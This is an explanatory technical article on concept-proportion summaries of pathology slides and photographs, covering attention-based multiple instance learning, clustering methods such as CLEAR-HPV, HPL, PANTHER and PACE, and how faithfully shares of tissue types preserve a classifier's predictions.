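# Concept-proportion summaries of images and slides: how much accuracy they keep and what they explain

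## What is a concept-proportion summary?

A concept-proportion summary gives the share of an image that belongs to each of a few kinds of visual content. For a pathology slide of a tumour, the entire summary might be "60% stroma, 30% keratinising tumour, 10% basaloid tumour". Stroma is the connective tissue around a tumour. Keratinising tumour cells make keratin, the protein of skin and hair, while basaloid ones look like the small dark cells at the base of the skin. The mixture matters to doctors because head and neck tumours with human papillomavirus (HPV) are often basaloid, those without it more commonly keratinise, and patients with the virus tend to live longer (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026, *CLEAR-HPV*).

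Those three percentages replace a great deal of data. A scanned slide can hold billions of pixels, too many for a classifier to process at once, so the software cuts it into small squares and turns each square into a list of about a thousand numbers. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 24,714 squares per slide for its test slides from lung cancer operations, which is about 25 million numbers at 1,024 per square. A lung biopsy, a far smaller piece of tissue, still gave 820 squares, or about 840,000 numbers. If a handful of percentages can replace all this and still lead to the right diagnosis, the diagnosis depends on less information than the size of the data suggests. Whether the percentages also explain how the original classifier reached its answer is a separate and harder question.

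### From tissue to prediction

The squares are called *tiles* on a slide and *patches* in a photograph. Lu and colleagues' system, CLAM, first separates the tissue from the empty glass, then cuts the tissue into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. Each tile then passes through an *encoder*, a neural network already trained on other images. CLAM's encoder was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while Qin and colleagues used UNI, which was trained on pathology slides. The encoder turns each tile into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers in CLAM and 1,536 in Qin and colleagues' work. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a pathologist could name, but tiles that look alike tend to get similar lists.

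Training a classifier also requires labels, but a hospital record may give only one for the whole slide, such as "HPV-positive", and nobody has marked which of the thousands of tiles justify it. *Multiple instance learning* (MIL) trains a classifier using only these slide-level labels. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) describes the slide as a bag of instances, here the tiles, with a single label. In the classical version, the bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. The classifier gives the same answer whatever order the tiles are in.

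The classifier now has to get from thousands of tile embeddings to one embedding for the slide. A plain average would do it, but a small tumour in a large piece of healthy tissue would then hardly register. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average, with weights that the model learns. A small network reads each tile's embedding *h*ᵢ and gives it a score *s*ᵢ. The *attention weight* of the tile is

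*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)],

which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The slide embedding is then *z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ. With only two tiles, scoring 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the slide embedding would lie close to the embedding of the higher-scoring tile. This step is *attention pooling*. CLAM adds two details: a layer that shortens each tile embedding from 1,024 numbers to 512 before pooling, and a separate set of attention weights for each possible diagnosis.

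The last step is a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each number in the slide embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It computes a total for each diagnosis and converts the totals into probabilities. Because a linear classifier is one of the simplest predictors, researchers also use it as a probe. If it can predict a property from an embedding, the embedding holds that property in an accessible form. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) point out in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* that without a limit on the probe's complexity, the best probe would just start again from the raw image.

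The *base classifier* is the trained model whose predictions a summary is meant to keep or explain. It already condenses the slide considerably, since CLAM's last layer receives 512 numbers rather than 25 million tile numbers. When Qin and colleagues describe going from 1,536 dimensions to 10, they are also comparing one vector per slide with another. That reduction is large, but much smaller than the raw count of tile numbers would suggest.

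### Shares of a whole

A *concept* is a learned group of similar tiles or patches. A clustering algorithm usually forms the groups, and each tile then goes to the group that it resembles most. Write *K* for the number of concepts and *N* for the number of tiles. The *concept-proportion vector* is the list *f*₁, …, *f*_K, where

*f*_k = (number of tiles in concept *k*) / *N*.

A slide with 1,000 tiles, of which 600 show stroma, 300 keratinising tumour and 100 basaloid tumour, has the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). We get the same vector if we replace each tile's embedding with a list of *K* numbers, with a 1 in the place of the tile's concept and 0 everywhere else, and take the plain average over the slide. The summary is therefore a kind of pooling that averages concept memberships, whereas the base classifier averages embeddings. We can also weight the average by the classifier's attention weights.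 If the 100 basaloid tiles together account for half of the slide's attention, the *attention-weighted proportion* of basaloid tumour is 50%, although it covers 10% of the tissue.

The shares sum to one, so *K* shares contain only *K* − 1 free numbers. If a slide with three concepts is 60% stroma and 30% keratinising tumour, the third concept must make up the remaining 10%. For the same reason, no share can change alone. Proportions also record only relative amounts, not the absolute amount of tumour. If the surgeon had removed a wider margin and the slide held another 1,000 tiles of stroma, the keratinising tumour would still fill 300 tiles, but its share would drop from 30% to 15%.

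Concept proportions are easy to confuse with *concept scores*, which a different family of models uses. The model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predicts the values of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those values. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the values at test time are probabilities. A score measures how strongly a named attribute is present, or how confident the model is that it is present, whereas a proportion measures how much of the input is of a certain kind. On the slide above, a hundred tiles show basaloid tumour, so the proportion is 0.1, but the score for "contains basaloid tumour" should be near 1. A score of 0.1 would mean that the slide probably contains none.

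Scores also don't need to sum to one, since a bird can have both a red wing and a hooked bill. A person who sees that the model has the wrong wing colour can correct that score, leave the others unchanged and have the model predict again. *Concept Bottleneck Models* presents this kind of correction as a main advantage of the design. Proportions can't be corrected one at a time, because they must sum to one. Someone who raises the share of basaloid tumour also has to decide which other tissue's share to lower.

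A concept bottleneck model learns from examples that people have labelled with concepts such as "wing colour", so each concept has an intended meaning from the start. A group of tiles has no name until somebody looks at it. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of such slide summaries, because a pathologist must inspect and label each cluster. Not every cluster will correspond to a kind of object or tissue. When Laina and colleagues grouped photographs by their embeddings, some clusters contained objects and others contained scenery, materials, textures or combinations of these. Names such as "stroma" and "basaloid tumour" in a summary are therefore a person's interpretation of groups that the algorithm formed by similarity.

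### Measuring what a summary keeps

*Accuracy* is the share of cases whose class is predicted correctly. It depends on the cut-off between the classes and on how common each class is. In Qin and colleagues' study, 138 of the 146 cervical cancer patients were HPV-positive, so labelling every patient positive without looking at a slide would give an accuracy of 94.5%.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or calling every case positive gives 0.5. Calculating AUC requires cases of both classes, so Qin and colleagues could report only accuracy for another of their patient groups, which contained only HPV-negative tumours.

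The *concordance index* applies the same idea to survival. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died sooner, and guessing again scores 0.5. A pair is comparable only if the records show who died first, so a patient who left the study after one year cannot be ranked against one who died after two years.

All these figures should come from cases not used in training, but pathology datasets are often too small to set aside a large test group, so researchers reuse the data through *cross-validation*. Lu and colleagues randomly split their patients ten times, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing among versions of the model and 10% for testing, and kept all slides from each patient in the same group. They then averaged the ten test results. The spread of those results deserves as much attention as the average, because a small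 test group can make the AUC vary widely. For example, Qin and colleagues' main group had 102 patients, 38 of them HPV-positive. A tenth of that group would hold about four positive and six negative patients, which makes 24 positive-negative pairs, so ranking one pair in the wrong order would change the AUC by about 0.04.

### Predicting the label and explaining the classifier

A summary can be used to predict the true label. *Creating small but meaningful representations of digital pathology images* (Gueréndel, Arnold and Torben-Nielsen, 2021) builds summaries for this purpose and for finding similar slides in an archive. It groups tiles from a large pool of slides and describes each slide by the proportion of its tiles in each group. This use involves no base classifier. The summary is judged against the true labels, so being more accurate than existing models counts as an improvement.

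A concept-proportion summary can also be used to explain a base classifier, as Qin and colleagues aim to do. They start from a trained MIL model and look for concepts among its internal embeddings. They say they aim only to retain the model's performance in a form people can read, not to raise accuracy. For this purpose, the summary should match the base classifier even when the classifier is wrong, so a summary that gets a slide right where the base classifier got it wrong has failed on that slide.

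The appropriate measure is *fidelity*, which is how often the summary leads to the same output as the base classifier. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the base classifier and the summary are each right on 80 of 100 slides. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong on the same 20 slides, but on only 60 if their errors do not overlap. Models with similar accuracy can also respond differently to corrections. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, some models with similar accuracy on both labels and concepts benefited unequally when the experimenters corrected their concept values.

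### Visual words and topics

The idea is older than the deep networks that now supply the embeddings. In the 2000s, computer vision researchers took it from text analysis, where a "bag of words" records how often each word occurs in a document and ignores the order. In *Modeling Scenes with Local Descriptors and Latent Aspects*, Quelhas, Monay and colleagues (2005) created an equivalent of words for images. They picked out conspicuous spots in photographs, described the edges around each spot with 128 numbers, and sorted about a million of these descriptions into as many as 1,000 groups, which they used as "visual words". They then counted how many spots in a new photograph fell into each group. A visual word did not always match a single kind of object; one group consisted mostly of eyes but also included windows.

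They then shortened the list with a topic model, probabilistic latent semantic analysis, which treats each photograph as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of visual words that tend to occur together. This replaced each photograph's 1,000 counts with 20 or 60 topic shares that sum to one. The error in telling cities from landscapes was 5.3% with the counts, 4.7% with 60 topics and 5.6% with 20. These differences are within the random variation of about one percentage point. The topics helped more when labels were scarce. With 167 labelled photographs for training, the error was 8.1% with 60 topics and 12.4% with the counts. Some topics clearly matched forests or city streets, but at least one grouped photographs that shared a texture and had no evident subject.

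In *Scene Classification via pLSA* (2006), Bosch, Zisserman and Muñoz reduced 1,500 visual words to 25 topics and sorted photographs into eight types of scene. They reported 86.65% correct with topics and 82.53% with the raw words. The topic method averaged 84.78% over fifteen repetitions, each with a new random split, so the real gain may well be nearer two points than four. They also compared their method with an earlier one by Vogel and Schiele, for which people had sorted 59,582 patches by hand into nine named concepts. The earlier method is close to a concept-proportion summary with the names supplied in advance, and the amount of hand sorting it required explains why later researchers preferred to let an algorithm form the groups.

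Topic shares differ from concept proportions because a topic model can count the same visual word towards different topics in different photographs, depending on what else is there. For example, a visual word that matches both eyes and windows can count towards faces in one photograph and buildings in another. The concept proportions defined above assign each tile to one concept regardless of what surrounds it. This makes them closer to a plain bag of visual words, but with a vocabulary of about ten instead of a thousand and a far richer description of each piece. *ProtoGTX* (2026) still uses proportions of this kind. It matches every tile of a slide to its nearest prototype, a typical embedding fixed in advance, and uses the resulting *K* shares as a target while training a new slide classifier.

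## How are the concepts learned and the proportions computed?

A method for computing concept proportions first learns the concepts, usually once and from many training slides, and then divides the tiles of each new slide among them. Four recent methods differ in how they do both steps. CLEAR-HPV, HPL and PANTHER are for pathology slides, and PACE is for photographs.

### Clustering inside a trained classifier

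CLEAR-HPV, the method of Qin and colleagues, starts from a trained base classifier, usually a CLAM model that they trained to predict HPV status. The classifier, including its encoder and attention weights, then stays fixed. CLEAR-HPV learns only the concepts and a simple rule for turning their proportions into a prediction.

The tile embeddings come from inside the classifier, where a layer converts each tile's UNI embedding into the embedding *h*ᵢ that goes into attention pooling. Qin and colleagues call the space of these embeddings the *h-space*. The layer learned its weights from the HPV labels, so distances in the h-space can reflect the classification task as well as how the tissue looks. Two tiles that look somewhat different may be close together if the difference is unrelated to HPV status.

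*K-means clustering* then forms the concepts. Each concept *k* has a *centroid* *μ*_k, the average embedding of its tiles. Write *c*(*i*) for the concept of tile *i*. K-means searches for the centroids and assignments that make the total squared distance between tiles and their centroids as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *μ*_c(i)‖².

The algorithm alternates between assigning every tile to the nearest centroid and moving every centroid to the average of its tiles. Neither step can increase the total, so the process converges. It doesn't always reach the best solution, so the starting positions matter. Using only training slides, Qin and colleagues find starting positions with a quick pass over small batches of tiles, then run ordinary k-means on all the tiles with *K* = 10. For a test slide, they keep the centroids fixed and assign each tile to the nearest one.

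A second version of the method gives some tiles more influence than others. The attention weights *a*ᵢ sum to one on every slide, so the average weight is 0.002 on a slide with 500 tiles and 0.00005 on a slide with 20,000. Qin and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of tiles on its slide, *w*ᵢ = *N* × *a*ᵢ, which makes the average weight 1 everywhere. The total to minimise becomes

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *μ*_c(i)‖².

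The weight multiplies a tile's distance to every centroid by the same factor, so it doesn't change which centroid is nearest. It does change where the centroids go, because each one now moves to the weighted average of its tiles' embeddings. Suppose a concept contains two tiles whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 10. Their plain average is 5, but with weights of 0.2 and 5.8 the centroid moves to about 9.7. Tiles with almost no attention are still assigned to a concept, but they have little influence on what the concepts are.

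### One slide, two vectors

Attention can enter a second time, when we compute the shares. The *attention-weighted proportion* of concept *k* is

*g*_k = (sum of *w*ᵢ over the tiles in concept *k*) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all tiles).

Suppose a slide has 100 tiles, of which 60 show stroma, 30 keratinising tumour and 10 basaloid tumour. Each stroma tile has a rescaled attention weight of 0.2, each keratinising tile 1, and each basaloid tile 5.8.

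| Concept | Tiles | Weight per tile | Total weight | Unweighted share | Attention-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroma | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Keratinising tumour | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Basaloid tumour | 10 | 5.8 | 58 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The weights add up to 100, so their mean is 1. The rescaling doesn't change the shares, because the factor *N* cancels from the numerator and denominator. It matters only during clustering, when tiles from many slides are pooled. Without it, a small biopsy would have as much total weight as a large piece of tissue.

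The unweighted 0.10 is the basaloid share of the tissue area, which a pathologist could check by outlining the basaloid regions on the slide. The attention-weighted 0.58 is the share of the classifier's attention that falls on basaloid tiles, so a classifier with different attention weights would give a different number for the same tissue. Reading 0.58 as the basaloid share of the tumour would overestimate that share almost sixfold.

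Extra background also dilutes attention-weighted shares less than unweighted ones. With another 60 stroma tiles on the slide, the basaloid share would fall from 0.10 to 0.06 without attention, but only from 0.58 to 0.52 with it. This assumes that each tile's score depends only on that tile, as it does in CLAM.

To get from either vector to a prediction, Qin and colleagues use a rule. They mark every concept whose average share is higher in the HPV-positive training slides than in the HPV-negative ones. For a new slide they add up the shares of the marked concepts and call the slide positive if the sum reaches a threshold. If basaloid tumour were the only marked concept, the example slide would score 0.10 without attention and 0.58 with it. Qin and colleagues describe the rule as free of additional trainable parameters, but the training data determine both the marks and the threshold. The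 labels behind the marks are the patients' HPV status and not the predictions of the base classifier, which means that the rule learns to predict the disease rather than to imitate CLAM. (They also fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the same vectors for comparison.)

### Grouping tiles without labels

Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning*, form concepts without a base classifier or any labels. They developed their method, Histomorphological Phenotype Learning (HPL), mainly on lung cancer. They cut the slides at low magnification into square tiles about 0.45 mm wide, discard tiles with less than 60% tissue, and adjust the colours to reduce staining differences between laboratories.

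HPL trains its own encoder with a technique called *Barlow Twins*. The software makes two distorted copies of every tile, for instance with altered colours or a slight zoom, and the encoder turns each copy into 128 numbers. Over a batch of tiles, the software then computes the correlation *C*ᵢⱼ between the *i*th number of the first copies and the *j*th number of the second copies. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

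Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ²,

where λ balances the two parts. The first part is small when a number comes out the same for both copies of a tile, which pushes the encoder to disregard colour and zoom. The second part is small when different numbers are uncorrelated. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the first part by producing the same measurement 128 times. Claudio Quiros and colleagues trained the encoder on 250,000 tiles, which took two to three days on a single graphics processor, and then froze it.

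They form the groups from a network of similar tiles instead of from centroids. They draw 200,000 training tiles at random and link each one to the 250 tiles with the closest embeddings. An algorithm called *Leiden community detection* then looks for communities, meaning sets of tiles with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It judges a division by its *modularity*:

(1/2*m*) Σ_c (*e*_c − *γ* *d*_c² / 2*m*).

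Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *e*_c is the number of links inside community *c*, counted once from each end, and *d*_c is the total number of link ends at its tiles. The term *d*_c² / 2*m* is the number of internal link ends expected if the links were random. A community therefore raises the score when its tiles have more links among themselves than expected by chance.

Suppose six tiles form two triangles joined by a single link, making seven links in all. With *γ* = 1, treating the triangles as two communities gives a modularity of 0.36, while putting all six tiles into one community gives 0. With *γ* = 0.1, the two communities score 0.81 and the single community scores higher, at 0.90. Claudio Quiros and colleagues control the number of concepts indirectly by setting *γ*, and a higher value produces more and smaller groups. For lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type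 of lung cancer, their chosen value gave 46 groups.

The Leiden algorithm starts with every tile as its own community. It moves tiles to neighbouring communities whenever this raises the modularity, checks whether any communities should be split further, then treats each community as a single point and repeats the procedure until nothing changes. HPL runs all of this twice, with a small amount of human judgement after the first run, before anyone names a concept. The researchers looked at the communities and removed those that consisted of artefacts, such as folds or blank glass. In the lung adenocarcinoma data, these communities contained 22,658 of the 432,231 tiles.

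A new tile gets its concept from its nearest neighbours among the tiles already in the network. A slide's summary is the percentage of its tissue area that belongs to each concept. All tiles are the same size, so this is the unweighted proportion from the example, computed over the tiles left after the two rounds of removal. A patient with several slides gets one vector for all of them together.

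Before these vectors enter a regression, Claudio Quiros and colleagues apply the *centred log-ratio*, which divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares and takes the logarithm. For the example slide, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) becomes (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). They say the regression needs variables that do not depend on each other, whereas shares must sum to one. The transformation doesn't fully remove this dependence, because the new values always sum to zero and the last one still follows from the others. However, adding background doesn't change the differences between the other values. With another 60 stroma tiles, all three values would change, but the gap between keratinising and basaloid tumour would still be 1.10, the logarithm of 30/10.

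The logarithm of zero is undefined, and many slides lack some concepts entirely, so the researchers replace each zero with a small number. In one analysis this number is 1/*K*², or about 0.05% with 46 concepts. A concept that goes from absent to 1% of the tissue then increases 21-fold, the same change on a logarithmic scale as going from 3% to 63%. Traces of a rare tissue can therefore strongly affect the regression's output, and the size of the effect depends partly on the arbitrary value that replaces zero.

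### A mixture model for each slide

CLEAR-HPV and HPL count a tile on the border between tumour and stroma entirely as one or the other. PANTHER, the method Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) present in *Morphological Prototyping for Unsupervised Slide Representation Learning in Computational Pathology*, counts such a tile partly towards each concept. It also uses UNI embeddings, here with 1,024 numbers, and first runs k-means on the tiles of all training slides. It then fits a separate statistical model to each slide, starting from the resulting centroids (16 in the main experiments).

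The model is a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the slide's tile embeddings as if they came from *K* clouds of points, each densest in the middle. Cloud *k* has a centre *μ*_k, a variance *v*_k for each of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding, and a *mixture weight* *π*_k, which is the proportion of tiles that come from it. The mixture weights sum to one and are PANTHER's concept proportions.

Nobody knows in advance which tile came from which cloud, so the software estimates this together with the clouds, using the *expectation-maximisation* algorithm. Its first half computes the probability *q*ᵢₖ that tile *i* belongs to concept *k*:

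*q*ᵢₖ = *π*_k 𝒩(*h*ᵢ; *μ*_k, *v*_k) / Σⱼ *π*_j 𝒩(*h*ᵢ; *μ*_j, *v*_j),

where 𝒩 is the density of a cloud at the tile's position. The second half updates the clouds with these probabilities:

*π*_k = Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ / *N*, *μ*_k = Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ *h*ᵢ / Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ, *v*_k = Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ (*h*ᵢ − *μ*_k)² / Σᵢ *q*ᵢₖ.

The proportion is still a count of tiles divided by *N*, but the count can now include fractions of a tile. Suppose that on the example slide the model gives each of the 30 keratinising tiles a probability of 0.8 of being keratinising and 0.2 of being basaloid, and assigns every other tile to a single concept with probability 1. The keratinising share is then 30 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.24 and the basaloid share is (10 + 30 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.16, whereas counting whole tiles gives 0.30 and 0.10.

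In principle the two halves alternate until the estimates stop changing, but Song and colleagues found one round sufficient. The proportions are then simpler than in the full model, because all clouds start with equal weights and a variance of 1, so a tile's probabilities depend only on its distances to the shared k-means centroids. If its squared distances to two centroids are 2 and 4 and all others are far away, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the squared distances differ by 10, the nearer concept gets more than 99%, which is almost the same as assigning the tile to it outright.

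The larger difference is that PANTHER keeps more than the proportions. For each concept, the slide's description contains the proportion, the centre and the variances, which makes 1 + 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,049 numbers, or 32,784 for 16 concepts. Only 16 of these are proportions. The centres describe how each tissue looks on that slide. If one patient's tumour cells are unusually large, the centre of the tumour concept can shift on that patient's slide. CLEAR-HPV uses the same centroid for every patient, so its summary loses this difference. A classifier that works well on PANTHER's full description may be relying on the centres, so its success doesn't show that proportions alone would have been enough.

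### Bringing in the classifier's prediction

*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) combines soft assignment with the attention weights of a base classifier. Its method, PACE, explains *vision transformers*, classifiers that cut a photograph into patches and repeatedly exchange information between the patch embeddings. A patch's embedding, and therefore its concept, can reflect other parts of the photograph as well as the patch itself. PACE uses the trained classifier's patch embeddings, its attention on each patch and its predicted label.

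Wang and colleagues model how the data could have arisen. Each image *m* first receives a vector of concept proportions *θ*_m from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over lists of shares that sum to one. Each patch then draws a concept according to these proportions, so a concept with a share of 0.3 is drawn for about 30% of the patches. The patch's embedding comes from that concept's Gaussian cloud, which is the same for all images. Finally, a linear classifier computes the probabilities of the predicted label from the average concept membership of the patches.

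The model converts each patch's attention weight into a "virtual count". In an image with *J* patches, a patch with attention weight *a*ⱼ counts as *J* × *a*ⱼ patches. Qin and colleagues later used the same rescaling in CLEAR-HPV. The last part of the model rewards concepts that come out alike for an image and a distorted copy of it, so that small changes to a photograph don't produce a different explanation.

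Explaining an image means running the story backwards, from the embeddings and the predicted label to the proportions. An exact calculation is not feasible, so Wang and colleagues use *variational inference*, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one that fits best. The search adjusts two sets of numbers in turn. The first set, *φ*ⱼₖ, holds the probability that patch *j* belongs to concept *k*. Three things raise this probability:

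- the patch's embedding is close to the centre of the concept, which matters more for a patch with high attention;
- the concept is already common in the rest of the image;
- the concept speaks for the label that the classifier predicted, or is common in the distorted copy.

The second set gives a total for each concept,

*γ*_k = *α*_k + Σⱼ *φ*ⱼₖ *a*ⱼ,

where *α*_k comes from the Dirichlet distribution and acts like a few imaginary patches of each concept. The proportion of concept *k* is then roughly *γ*_k divided by the sum of all the totals. During training, the software also updates the clouds after each pass through the images, moving every centre to the average of its patches, weighted by attention and by probability. For a test image the clouds stay fixed and only *φ* and *γ* change.

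This proportion would equal CLEAR-HPV's attention-weighted share if there were no imaginary patches and every probability were 0 or 1. On the example slide, adding one imaginary patch per concept would change the totals from 12, 30 and 58 to 13, 31 and 59, giving shares of 0.13, 0.30 and 0.57. With the imaginary patches added, the scale of the weights no longer cancels, so it affects the shares. Wang and colleagues describe virtual counts, but their printed formula uses the unscaled attention weights. If those weights sum to one, adding the same imaginary patches gives shares of 0.28, 0.325 and 0.395, which are much closer to an even split.

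In PACE, as in the older topic models, a concept is more probable for a patch if it is common elsewhere in the image, so identical patch embeddings can lead to different concepts in different photographs. The effect is strongest for a patch with very little attention, because its own embedding hardly counts and its concept depends mostly on the other patches.

The predicted label has a similar effect. Given the same embeddings but a different label, PACE would compute somewhat different proportions. The label's influence on a single patch is small, because the formula divides it by the number of patches, but it pushes all the patches of an image in the same direction. PACE uses the predicted label for test images as well as training images, which complicates any test of how well its proportions predict that label.

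### The choices that separate the methods

| Method | Do labels shape the embeddings? | Assignment | Weight of each tile or patch | Description of one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-HPV | Yes | Hard | Equal or by attention | 10 shares |
| HPL | No | Hard | Equal | 46 shares for lung adenocarcinoma |
| PANTHER | No | Soft | Equal | 16 shares, with a centre and variances for each concept |
| PACE | Yes, and the predicted label also affects the shares | Soft | By attention | 100 shares |

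Hard assignment gives shares that anyone can verify by counting tiles. However, near the border between two concepts, a slight change in staining can move a whole tile from one to the other. Such moves may cancel out over thousands of tiles, but not if a different scanner shifts all the embeddings in the same direction. Soft assignment gives shares that change more gradually, but their meaning is less definite. A share of 0.10 can come from 10 tiles in 100 that clearly show basaloid tumour, or from 100 tiles that each have a 10% probability of showing it.

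Embeddings trained without the label can be used for many purposes. Claudio Quiros and colleagues used one set of concepts to study both survival and tumour recurrence in lung cancer patients. But concepts from such embeddings divide tissue by its general appearance, so a single concept may group together tissue that a particular classifier needs to tell apart. Clustering the classifier's own embeddings makes this less likely, since training on the label tends to enlarge the differences that matter for the task. Qin and colleagues also ran their k-means directly on the UNI embeddings, so the two kinds of concept can be compared using the same clustering method.

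Weighting is a separate decision from clustering. Qin and colleagues computed both unweighted and attention-weighted shares for concepts from the h-space, and one could do the same with HPL's concepts. That would require first training a classifier with attention weights for a particular task, and the resulting shares would describe the tissue only as weighted by that classifier.

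## When do proportions preserve a prediction, and what do they discard?

The attention-weighted shares are already part of the base classifier's own calculation. Attention pooling computes the slide embedding *z* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, and we can add up the terms of this sum in any order, for instance one concept at a time. The attention weights sum to one, so the tiles of concept *k* have a total weight of *g*_k, the attention-weighted share. Write *m*_k for the average embedding of these tiles on this slide, again weighted by attention:

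*m*_k = (sum of *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ over the tiles in concept *k*) / *g*_k.

Then

*z* = Σ_k *g*_k *m*_k.

This identity is exact, and it would hold even if we sorted the tiles into groups at random. The approximation comes from the summary, which keeps *g*_k and drops *m*_k. To rebuild the slide embedding from the shares alone, we have to use the same embedding for concept *k* on every slide, and the natural choice is the centroid *μ*_k. The rebuilt embedding is Σ_k *g*_k *μ*_k, and it differs from the true one by

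Σ_k *g*_k (*m*_k − *μ*_k).

The error is small if each concept's tiles look, on average, like that concept's tiles on other slides. A concept whose tiles look different adds little error if it makes up a small share of the slide.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

A linear classifier's score is *w*·*z* + *b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in *z* plus a constant. Suppose a score above zero means HPV-positive. The rebuilt embedding's score is Σ_k *g*_k (*w*·*μ*_k) + *b*, which multiplies each concept's share by a fixed coefficient. This score differs from the true score by Σ_k *g*_k *w*·(*m*_k − *μ*_k). The prediction stays the same as long as this difference is smaller in size than the true score's distance from zero.

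An example with invented numbers shows that the overall size of the error can be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. Each embedding has two numbers, and the classifier uses only the first, so *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. The centroid is (−2, 0) for keratinising tumour and (3, 0) for basaloid tumour. Two slides both have attention-weighted shares of 0.4 keratinising and 0.6 basaloid.

| | Slide A | Slide B |
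|---|---|---|
| Mean of the keratinising tiles | (−1.8, 5) | (−2, 0) |
| Mean of the basaloid tiles | (2.9, 4) | (1, 0) |
| True slide embedding | (1.02, 4.4) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Embedding rebuilt from the shares | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Error | (0.02, 4.4) | (−1.2, 0) |
| Classifier's prediction | Positive | Negative |
| Prediction from the shares | Positive | Positive |

The tiles on slide A are far from both centroids, but almost entirely in a direction the classifier ignores, so the score changes by only 0.02. Slide B has a much smaller clustering error but gets the wrong prediction. K-means minimises distance in all directions equally, so tight clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful summary.

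A constant offset is also harmless if we fit a new linear classifier to the shares. For example, attention may favour the most typical basaloid tiles, which shifts *m*_k from the plain centroid by the same amount on every slide. The new classifier can correct this by changing the coefficient for basaloid tumour, but it can't correct an offset that varies from slide to slide. For a linear classifier with attention pooling, the shares therefore preserve the score to the extent that *w*·*m*_k is the same on every slide.

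### Where the identity stops

The identity uses attention-weighted shares, and in general the unweighted shares *f*_k don't determine them. They do if all tiles of a concept receive the same attention. Write *e*_k for the relative weight of a tile in concept *k*, such as the 0.2, 1 and 5.8 in the earlier example. Then *g*_k = *f*_k *e*_k / Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *e*ⱼ, and the score from the centroids is

Σ_k *f*_k *e*_k (*w*·*μ*_k + *b*) / Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *e*ⱼ.

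The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator, which is a weighted sum of the plain tissue percentages. A linear classifier on those percentages can therefore make the same predictions as one on the attention-weighted shares. This no longer works if attention varies within a concept, for instance if the classifier attends only to stroma tiles with many immune cells.

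Qin and colleagues' rule also departs from the identity because it simply adds up the shares of the marked concepts, which makes every coefficient 1 or 0. A marked concept that the classifier treats as weak evidence for HPV therefore counts as much as one it treats as strong evidence. If the rule fails on a slide, a better-weighted sum of the same shares may still succeed.

Some classifiers don't average the tile embeddings in this way. TransMIL, which Qin and colleagues also summarised, passes the tiles through transformer layers that let each tile influence the others. A basaloid tile can then affect the score differently depending on what else is on the slide, so no fixed coefficient for basaloid tumour reproduces the score. Replacing TransMIL with ten shares lowered the AUC by 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the version of the summary, compared with at most 0.02 for two classifiers without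 such layers. This fits the theory, but the AUCs varied by 0.05 to 0.14 between test groups, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the classifier pools by attention but has a non-linear last step, the identity still describes *z*, but there is no longer a single direction *w* in which errors matter. A linear classifier on the shares may also be too simple. Suppose the last step calls a slide positive only if it contains both tumour and immune cells. A slide with half of each is positive, while a slide with only one type is negative. A linear score for the mixed slide is the average of the scores for the two pure slides, so it can't be above zero if both of those are below. A non-linear classifier can classify all three slides correctly from the same shares.

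### Differences within a concept

Suppose two slides are both 40% stroma and 60% tumour. On one, the tumour nuclei are small and regular. On the other, they are large and irregular, which pathologists grade as more aggressive. If all the tumour tiles belong to one concept, the two slides have identical summaries. A classifier trained to predict grade would separate the slides through *m*_k, but the summary can't reproduce that distinction. A classifier trained to predict HPV status might ignore these differences in the nuclei, in which case the summary loses nothing it uses.

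PANTHER keeps each concept's mean and variances on the slide for this reason. Song and colleagues argue that a good summary must describe what each kind of tissue looks like as well as how much of it there is. The mean can separate the two slides above, and the variances can separate a tumour with uniform nuclei from one that mixes small and very large nuclei but has the same average. The variances may help predict the true label, but they add nothing to a reconstruction of *z*, because a classifier with attention pooling receives only the averages *m*_k.

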